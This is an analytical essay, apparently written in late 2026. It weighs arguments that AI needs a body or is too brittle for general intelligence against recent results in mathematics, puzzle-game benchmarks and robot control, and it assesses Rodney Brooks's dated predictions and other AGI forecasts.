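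Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems" from complex systems. They class everything engineers build, including neural networks, as logic systems. A logic system has a fixed set of variables, its long-run behaviour follows stable statistics, and it works in much the same way wherever it is. The weather, animals and conversations are complex systems. Their variables change, as when a child learns to swim, and their behaviour depends on context. Watching children in a playground for longer, for example, does not reveal a law that they will go on following. Because a mathematical model needs a fixed set of variables and a learning program needs representative samples, Landgrebe and Smith infer that neither design nor training can produce a machine that copes with a world made of complex systems.

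The weak step in their argument is the inference that a machine with an imperfect model must be incompetent. Weather forecasts are one of their own examples of models that go wrong over longer periods, yet tomorrow's forecast is good enough to plan a picnic. Similarly, in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem about learning, unrepresentative training data raise the upper bound on errors but don't guarantee failure.

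Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that machine learning could not produce real conversation, and that no one could build an agent able to respond spontaneously over a longer period, as people do. Language models now do this routinely. They still make some mistakes that no person would make, so the prediction may be true if it is read strictly, as saying that every such system will eventually fail in an inhuman way. But that could be true even of a system that did most office work. Driverless cars are another problem for the argument, because Landgrebe and Smith give a self-driving car as an example of a machine acting in an open environment, and Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles in one.

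They could reply that a car does not keep itself alive or reproduce. They also hold that any adequate definition of intelligence must include coping with open surroundings, so a program that solved every open problem in mathematics would still be less intelligent than a bee. People can define the word that way, but we cannot learn from a definition which kinds of cognitive work machines will be able to do.

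### The mathematics of 2026

By late November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The Riemann hypothesis is about a function closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed, and states that all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a known and uninteresting set. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed.

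In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for a fluid under an outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November. The same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that separate tools checked that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement.

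Claude, which has no body, supplied some of the most advanced reasoning in the proof, although Alpöge, a human mathematician, chose the general direction. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of collaboration. Alpöge said that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he did not yet understand all the arguments. His announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits Claude with a surprising choice central to the method.

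This refutes the premise that advanced reasoning has to be built on bodily skill, but not the premise that bodily skill is hard. If anything, it supports Moravec's remark that abstract thought is not intrinsically very difficult, since machines reached the highest level of mathematics before they could reliably load a dishwasher. It also provides little evidence about whether symbols need a body to have meaning, because Lean checks only whether each line follows from earlier ones and would accept the proof whether or not the symbols meant anything to the system that wrote it.

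Defenders of embodiment can answer that mathematics is a closed world with checkable answers. A system can try millions of steps and learn at once whether each is valid, without anyone getting hurt. Most human work doesn't allow this. No program can certify that a wedding plan will please both families, for example, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that models which solve the hardest mathematical problems will struggle with that kind of task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything that people can definitely test, which would include much of programming and engineering but not everything people do.

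This is a good reply, but it makes quick and reliable tests the requirement instead of a body. If the obstacle is a lack of such tests, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for overcoming it. Robots have improved faster at somersaults than at housework, largely because somersaults are easier to simulate. A system without a body could become good at law or accounting if someone found a dependable way to grade its work.

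### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions and, unlike mathematical problems, no stated goal. A player has to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 environments.

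The score measures how efficiently a system learns, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence. For each level, it compares the number of actions the system took, *a*, with the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, *h*:

level score = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person needed 10 actions, a system that needs 12 scores about 69 per cent and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Trying everything at random therefore scores close to zero. Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game.

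These games are situated but not embodied, in Brooks's terms. The system's actions change what it sees next, but it has no sensors or muscles, and the game doesn't advance until the system acts. The games also come close to Edelman's unlabelled world, because nobody tells the player what the objects are or which events are good. The designers have still done some abstraction, since a flat grid puzzle has no shadows, clutter or blurred edges.

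In March every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In one of the experiments behind the test, Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly brittle. With software that people had written for a particular game, it scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played that spring. The models often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Frogger, because the two looked loosely alike. GPT-5.5 treated a puzzle about combinations of keys as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and so wasted its moves. Opus 4.7 worked out that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but not that it had to rotate the container to aim the paint.

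Scores then rose very quickly.

| Results reported (2026) | Model | Standard set-up (%) | With a provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
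| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two columns differ in what a model retains between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that this makes a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard figures are better for comparing companies, because all of them face the same conditions. The adapter figures seem fairer for comparing models with people, who do not forget their train of thought after every move. Unlike the software that helped Opus 4.6, an adapter contains no strategy for any particular game.

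ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Astra did this by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, using its own shorthand to record the state of play and plan moves. This is a problem for Brooks's case against explicit world models, but less of one for Edelman's argument, because Astra made up its own categories.

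Not all of the rise from under 1 per cent reflects a general ability to handle the unfamiliar, because developers of the later models knew what kind of test was coming. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model released after the format was published, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than the older model. Keeping the test games secret stops a company from training on the answers, but not from training on hundreds of similar games, which makes the whole genre part of the environment the model was built for. As ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* notes, the organisers do not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed environments.

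Even allowing for that, the results are strong evidence against the conclusion that AI without a body must stay narrow. Brooks and Edelman expected abilities such as exploring an unfamiliar environment and discovering its goal to come from moving around in the world.

### General models in charge of robots

A more direct test is to give a body to a model that developed without one. In an early test of this kind, Butter-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in October 2025, language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through household errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95 per cent. The robot's own software handled the driving, so the models struggled mainly with planning movements through space and understanding what the people around them needed.

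Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a model could help people program a robot. Eight of the company's researchers, none of them roboticists, were randomly split into two teams and programmed four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other, and only that team made much progress towards getting a robot to fetch a ball by itself. Ilie, Freeman and Troy returned to the experiment in *Project Fetch* (June 2026), with newer models working alone. According to AI Beat's *Project Fetch Phase Two* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 could bring the robot to roughly the right place but could not retrieve the ball. Retrieving it requires constant small corrections based on the camera picture as the robot closes in, and the model controlled the robot poorly at this stage.

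*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across a range of machines. Language models directly controlled a simulated arm in kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, using camera images and force readings to choose each movement of the gripper. They completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of tasks. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the simulation paused while the model produced each response. Without the pause, a model would have had to respond about 83 times a second, but the models of the time managed only one response every few seconds.

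The models did much better when another program handled the details of movement. Some wrote Python controllers that kept a four-legged robot balanced, and others used a ready-made walking program to steer a robot through mazes. But language models usually lowered a VLA's performance when they supervised it, although the best ones helped on tasks that the VLA could not do alone. Berman and colleagues also devised a pinball-like game that could not have been in any model's training data. On tasks of this kind, newer models were hardly better than older ones at the first attempt, but they improved much more on later attempts. That improvement is useful for a machine in an unfamiliar environment, provided that the first failure does no harm.

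Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Hindustan Times notes was not designed to interact with the physical world. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm with a set of brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result after five iterations was remarkably good, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. This evidence has the usual weaknesses of a demonstration, since an OpenAI employee chose the task and showed the outcome. Painting also tolerates small errors that would break a plate if the arm were handling one.

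Repeated trials by Robocurve, an independent tester, are more informative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 put a block in a bowl in 5 per cent of attempts, and Astra did so in 95 per cent. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, against 8 for Fable 5.1, but in only 2 of 20 on a trickier task. The improvement on the easy task is far too large to be luck. The result on the harder task suggests that Astra's control of a robot arm worsens quickly as the required precision increases.

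The same newspaper describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology in which Astra directs a Unitree humanoid. The robot explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and the system built a simulated copy from the camera and laser readings. The robot then threw away spoiled milk and juice, and found a person's tablets in a drawer without being told where they were. The system needed no training data from that kitchen. Its design resembles Shakey's more than Herbert's, since a planner works from a central model of the room and calls on five ready-made skills such as grasping. So far the team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, with long pauses between movements.

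A larger test appeared on 25 November, five days after the Riemann proof. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine of them write code to control a simulated humanoid, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and was then tested in scenes with altered layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, scored 46.1.

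Average scores hide large differences between tasks. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Any model that got a box onto a shelf did so by pressing it between the robot's palms. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told that it was fragile. The test scenes differed from the practice scenes, but without scores from the practice scenes, the test cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the change.

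Part of the trouble is how the model is connected to the robot. Robocurve left the model Astra unchanged but gave it tools for adjusting its speed and sending several commands at once. Its successes at standing three bottles upright with real robot arms rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks a single large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board a robot. Shen's caution is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' field tests, in which the general models failed at most tasks, as did the unprepared VLAs.

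If skills learned without a body were confined to text, Astra should have been useless with an arm, so even its modest success counts against that view. A defender of embodiment could say that Astra succeeded only once it had been given a body. But Brooks thought reasoning had to grow out of competent movement, and Astra could already reason before it acquired some competence at movement.

### Second-hand experience

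The best remaining defence of grounding is that these models depend on human bodies indirectly, because people with hands and eyes produced the text and pictures used to train them. A sentence such as "she shifted the heavy tray to her hip to open the door" contains information about weight, balance and doors, and a model trained on billions of such sentences may learn much of what people learn through their bodies. Similarly, someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that scarlet is closer to crimson than to green.

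This would explain why transfer to robots works at all, and it preserves a weaker form of the premise, that meaning may require someone to have had a body. But the weaker form doesn't support the conclusion, because if a machine can get its grounding from human writing, a developer who wants general intelligence does not have to begin with a robot.

How much a model can inherit from people's physical experience probably depends on what they write down. Writers often mention where things are, what they are for and in what order to use them. They hardly ever describe how far to curl each finger around a wet plate, and many could not if they tried. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, points out that people can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, which no robot hand can match. The humanoid results follow this division closely, with full marks for navigating a warehouse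 and almost none for picking up dishes.

Companies that train robots on physical data see this gap as an opportunity. In August 2026 the start-up Generalist showed a robot running its model GEN-1.5 putting a block into a bowl covered with a piece of paper. The robot removed the paper first without being asked. Pete Florence, the company's chief executive, had worried that all such flexibility came from the underlying language model, and he took the result as a sign that physical data contributed too. The next day, Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5, a general model, could do the same task by controlling a robot directly, though it took seven minutes compared with the specialised model's seven seconds.

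## What brittleness implies for forecasts of AGI

Rodney Brooks thinks forecasts of AI often go wrong because people infer too much from what they see a system do. Someone who watches a robot take a sheet of paper off a bowl before dropping in a block, for example, may conclude that it understands bowls and will soon be able to set a table. Brooks summarizes his present view in three laws of AI. First, people who see a system perform one task usually greatly overestimate its competence in related tasks. Second, most successful systems have a person somewhere in the loop who makes up for their mistakes. Third, unless developers restrict where a system works, it will keep running into special cases that take decades to find and fix. If he is right, general intelligence is much further off than the demonstrations suggest.

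### What one performance reveals

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) explained why people overestimate AI. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park will also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby could play. An image-labelling program of 2017 could caption the photograph correctly but answer neither question. Also, when researchers write that a program "learns" or "plans", they usually mean something much narrower than what people do, but readers assume the human meaning.

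In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced the field's repeated overconfidence to four fallacies. One is treating success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, when it may lead no further. The others are assuming that what people find easy is easy for machines, giving programs names that exaggerate their abilities, and assuming that intelligence is all in the brain. Like Brooks, she explained why forecasts fail, but this explanation cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

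Experts make the same mistake. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton now says this didn't happen because cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans. The second reason fits Brooks's first law. Neither reason has much to do with brittleness, because the prediction would still have failed if a program could read every scan perfectly in every hospital.

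The first law also weakens a common argument for pessimism. If machines can have one skill without the others that accompany it in people, a machine's failure at one task is as poor a guide to its other abilities as a success. For example, people who watched a humanoid fail to load a dishwasher in November 2026 could not have inferred that AI was bad at mathematics. A failure may also be temporary. Language models that accept pictures now answer Brooks's Frisbee questions easily.

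### Helpers and the long tail

Brooks illustrates the second law with supermarkets without checkouts, where customers walked out with what they wanted and the system charged their cards. He reports that each customer took up an hour or more of remote workers' time, because they had to watch the video repeatedly to see what had gone into the basket. Anyone judging AI by a visit to the shop would have credited the software with the workers' skill.

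Brooks supports his third law by contrasting chess with driving. Chess programs came to beat every human player largely through computing power, because no unexpected pieces appear on a chessboard. A human driver may meet a tornado, a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam, and copes by using knowledge that has nothing to do with driving. Brooks argues that a machine without such general knowledge needs training for each of these cases, of which there may be a million.

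How serious this is depends on how rare the cases are. Suppose a car meets a surprise every thousand miles on average. If there are 1,000 kinds of surprise, each turns up once in a million miles, and a fleet that has driven 270 million miles, roughly Waymo's total, will almost certainly have met them all. If there are a million kinds, each turns up once in a billion miles. The same fleet will have met only about 24 per cent of them and will still meet a new kind about every 1,300 miles. Engineers who fix one kind at a time will finish if there are 1,000 kinds but will make little progress if there are a million.

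Waymo's safety record suggests that a car can handle many surprises without specific training for each, since slowing down is a sensible response to both tumbleweed and styrofoam. Brooks calls the fixes "AI-complete", which roughly means that a proper fix would require a more powerful AI than the one being fixed. This makes his third law less pessimistic than it sounds, because if the machine lacks general knowledge, a model that has learned it elsewhere, for instance from text, might handle many special cases at once. In that case, the decades engineers have spent on separate repairs would be a poor basis for predicting how much longer the work will take.

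### Why Brooks expects robot hands to stay clumsy

Brooks makes his most detailed argument about the future in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), where he argues that the makers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train robots on videos of people at work. Such videos show where the fingers go but not what they feel. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

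Robot makers hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all learned from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers first had to prepare those data in ways that suited each problem. Speech systems, for example, usually start by splitting sound into frequency bands. This technique has roots in the compression of telephone calls, for which engineers had worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs. No one has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

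He also doubts that a policy is the right thing to learn, because people handling an object often seem to follow a plan and adjust that plan by touch, rather than only reacting to what they sense at each moment.

One reader of Brooks's essay pointed out that sceptics had said much the same about learning language from text alone. Brooks concedes in the essay that language models succeeded without the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need. But a language model produces the same kind of data it learns from, whereas a robot learning from video has to produce forces, which video does not record. Video does show some effects of those forces, such as a sponge being squashed, and a robot can discover others by trial and error. The lack of touch data is therefore a reason to expect robots to learn slowly, but not to conclude that they cannot learn.

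Researchers have also begun to collect data on touch. In a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what it touches, while the person feels some of the resistance at the joints. Brooks welcomes this work but still expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His essay makes a good case against relying on video but a weaker one for that date, because a company that finds video inadequate can start collecting other kinds of data.

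### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks was once much too optimistic himself. In 1987 he aimed to reach insect-level intelligence within two years. A decade later he wrote that behaviour-based robots had mostly imitated how insects move and navigate, which is only part of what insects do.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverse cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has reviewed it every year since. He had become far more cautious by then, and did not expect an AI system with the ongoing existence of a mouse before 2030. Most of the predictions give the earliest year in which something might happen. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that they had held up pretty well but had been slightly too optimistic overall. He settled several more in July 2026, some before their dates, in *House Cleaning My January 1,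 2018 Predictions*. The table separates predictions about physical machines from those about software.

| Kind | Prediction from January 2018 | Predicted date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo aimed to reach ten major cities |
| | Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo runs such services, with remote helpers |
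| | Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by July, according to Brooks |
| | Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2025 | No plausible one by July, according to Brooks |
| | Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one task by July, according to Brooks |
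| | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Better suction grippers, slow progress on jointed hands |
| Digital | A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Language models, which use deep learning |
| | Conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context | Laboratory: not before 2023; in use: 2025 | Not achieved by January, according to Brooks |

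Brooks's physical predictions did well, except for his prediction that driverless taxis would not let customers choose their own stops before 2032. Waymo's customers were doing so years earlier, although one of its cars recently dropped Brooks somewhere other than his house. Brooks has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for results that look like something he expected much later but rely on people behind the scenes. Remote staff matter, but his 2018 wording did not mention them, and it is hard to prove a forecaster wrong if he decides afterwards which results count.

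It is also easy to be right when predicting that something will not happen before a given date. Someone who had said in 2018 that nothing on the list would happen before 2100 would have a good record too. Brooks deserves credit only where well-informed people expected something sooner, as they often did. He recalls that some people took offence when he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5 per cent.

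Brittleness does not hold back electric cars, and it did not delay the Mars missions that Brooks rightly expected to be late. His full record of predictions is therefore better evidence that new machines arrive and spread slowly than that brittleness slows them. His predictions about homes, parcels and care are more relevant, because those robots would have to work in places nobody had prepared for them.

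Brooks's newest forecasts, which run to the start of 2036, will be harder to score. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. A list of tasks would give a clearer test. His colleague Benjie Holson has proposed fifteen such tasks, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

Brooks's predictions about software have held up less well. He counts the rise of language models as the "next big thing" he had predicted, but he also explains that they are built on deep neural networks, the method he had expected something else to overtake. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of classes, and he treated this as a sign of how far AI was from improving itself. In 2026 Claude helped produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann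 hypothesis.

In his essay on the three laws, Brooks wrote that "LLMs cannot reason at all" and that people who say they do will badly misjudge how well the technology will work. Since then, Claude has made a choice central to the method of the Riemann proof, and other language models have worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. Brooks made successful prediction the test, and people who thought the models were reasoning had a better idea of what the models would soon achieve, even if one reserves the word "reasoning" for what people do.

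Brooks's longest-range forecast is also his least supported. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* (2018), he suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. He compared it with gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015. A different example would suggest a much shorter wait, since physicists had a nuclear reactor running four years after the discovery of fission.

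### Forecasters who expected too little

Recent forecasts have usually underestimated progress in digital AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but allowing 6 to 18 months for what they promised in six months would have given fairly accurate forecasts. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

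Eighteen months is a short period compared with the more than eight years that Brooks's list covers, and a review written just after rapid progress will favour forecasters who expected it. The two reviews also measure different things, since a model can take a mathematics test without interacting with the physical world. Todd's findings are therefore compatible with Brooks's successful predictions about robots, but not with his claims about language models.

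The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly moved its forecast dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median estimate for a milestone called the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

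The group went further in a November 2026 update. All the forecasters behind it thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

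None of this evidence comes from robots. Robots could still be failing at household tasks in 2040 without making the Automated Coder any less likely. But if "virtually all tasks" included nursing and plumbing, evidence from a software laboratory would be much weaker support for the forecast.

Brooks's usual objection to such forecasts is that trends stop. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but Apple's best iPhone that year had 256. Growth ended when people could carry all their music with them.

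The objection applies to the AI Futures Project's original model, which relied on measurements of how long a coding task AI could complete. But the objection is incomplete without a reason to expect this trend to stop. Customers had no use for an iPod with more storage, whereas an AI company has an obvious use for a better AI researcher. A shortage of money, electricity or chips is more likely to stop the trend.

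Brooks also objects that people confuse research with its effects. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* estimates that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically needs another twenty years or more to spread, and that changing the economy takes over fifty years. When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always want to believe their own time is special. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the periods are constant. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared.

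It is still useful to distinguish forecasts of when AGI will exist from forecasts of what it will do to the economy, because the first can be correct even if the second are off by decades. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but finds it puzzling that the growth and job losses they expected have not followed.

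### Which forecasts depend on brittleness

Brittleness matters most where a failure does harm before anyone can catch it. Suppose an AI finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a hundred, and a computer checks every attempt. 500 independent attempts have a more than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one valid proof (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). A robot that puts away 500 plates and succeeds with 99 out of every 100 is far more reliable on each attempt, but it will break about five plates, and its owner will want to replace it.

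Forecasts of unattended physical work depend heavily on brittleness, because a robot that helps a frail person out of the bath cannot discard its failed attempts, and every bathroom is different. Brittleness matters less in digital research, where researchers can often test an idea before they rely on it. But an experiment may take a month of expensive computing, and no program can check in advance whether it is worth running. An AI researcher whose judgement failed on unfamiliar questions could waste a great deal of money.

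What brittleness implies for AGI forecasts depends on how AGI is defined. In 2017 Brooks described AGI research as an attempt to build autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. By that definition, robots that struggle in unfamiliar kitchens are direct evidence that AGI is some way off. If AGI only has to do cognitive work, it could arrive while robots still need human help on stairs.

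Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* abandons the term and proposes the "Obsoleting Machine", which could join a team indefinitely and do a job from start to finish. It adds that automating 99.9 per cent of a process can be very different from automating all of it. Brittleness matters a good deal to this definition, even for office work, because the unfamiliar cases are likely to be in the remaining 0.1 per cent.

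Forecasters often make claims about software and robots together. For example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, predicted in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product". The second prediction could easily come true even if the first were wrong.

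### Whether digital AI could speed up robotics

Advances in AI may speed up robotics. An AI that can do research could build better simulators, design better robot hands and find ways for robots to learn from fewer examples. General models such as GPT-6 Astra already control robot arms with some success. If AI takes over much of robotics research, the field's slow progress so far will be a less reliable guide to its future pace.

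Brooks would reply that machines still have to be built and tested. Suppose a new robot hand takes ten years to develop, four for design and programming and six for building and testing. If AI makes design and programming ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 years, and even making them instant would only reduce that to six.

However, the six-year total would fall to 3.4 years if better simulation halved the physical work. Running trials in parallel can also save time, since a thousand robots collect as much experience in a day as one robot does in nearly three years. Building that many robots takes money and factories, which a company with a very capable AI might well be able to get.

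It is harder to speed up tests of a robot's endurance. A Sawyer robot made by Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years of running time, when a factory in Oregon shut it down in late 2025. Engineers can wear out a new robot hand faster by working it harder, but they may miss faults that only develop slowly.

Cost is another limit. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's estimate that robots that can lift what people lift are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four. In *The Myth Buster*, an interview with Newsweek, Brooks says that the price of robots that move things around will not fall exponentially. Yet the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by a factor of about 3.6 in two years. Part of that drop may reflect sales of smaller models, which could not lift a patient. But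 Brooks's estimate covers only the savings from making robots smaller, and mass production can also lower prices.

A full-sized humanoid also has to be safe to stand next to. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and does far more damage when it falls. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized one while it is walking. Better software could make falls rarer, but a robot that balances with its motors may still topple if it loses power.

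Engineers can avoid some of these problems by giving up the human shape. Suction grippers have become much better at picking items out of jumbled piles, partly because a soft cup adapts to an object's surface without clever control. Brooks thinks that special-purpose hands for fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts could each open a large market. Such robots could take over a good deal of physical work even if each were useless outside its own job.
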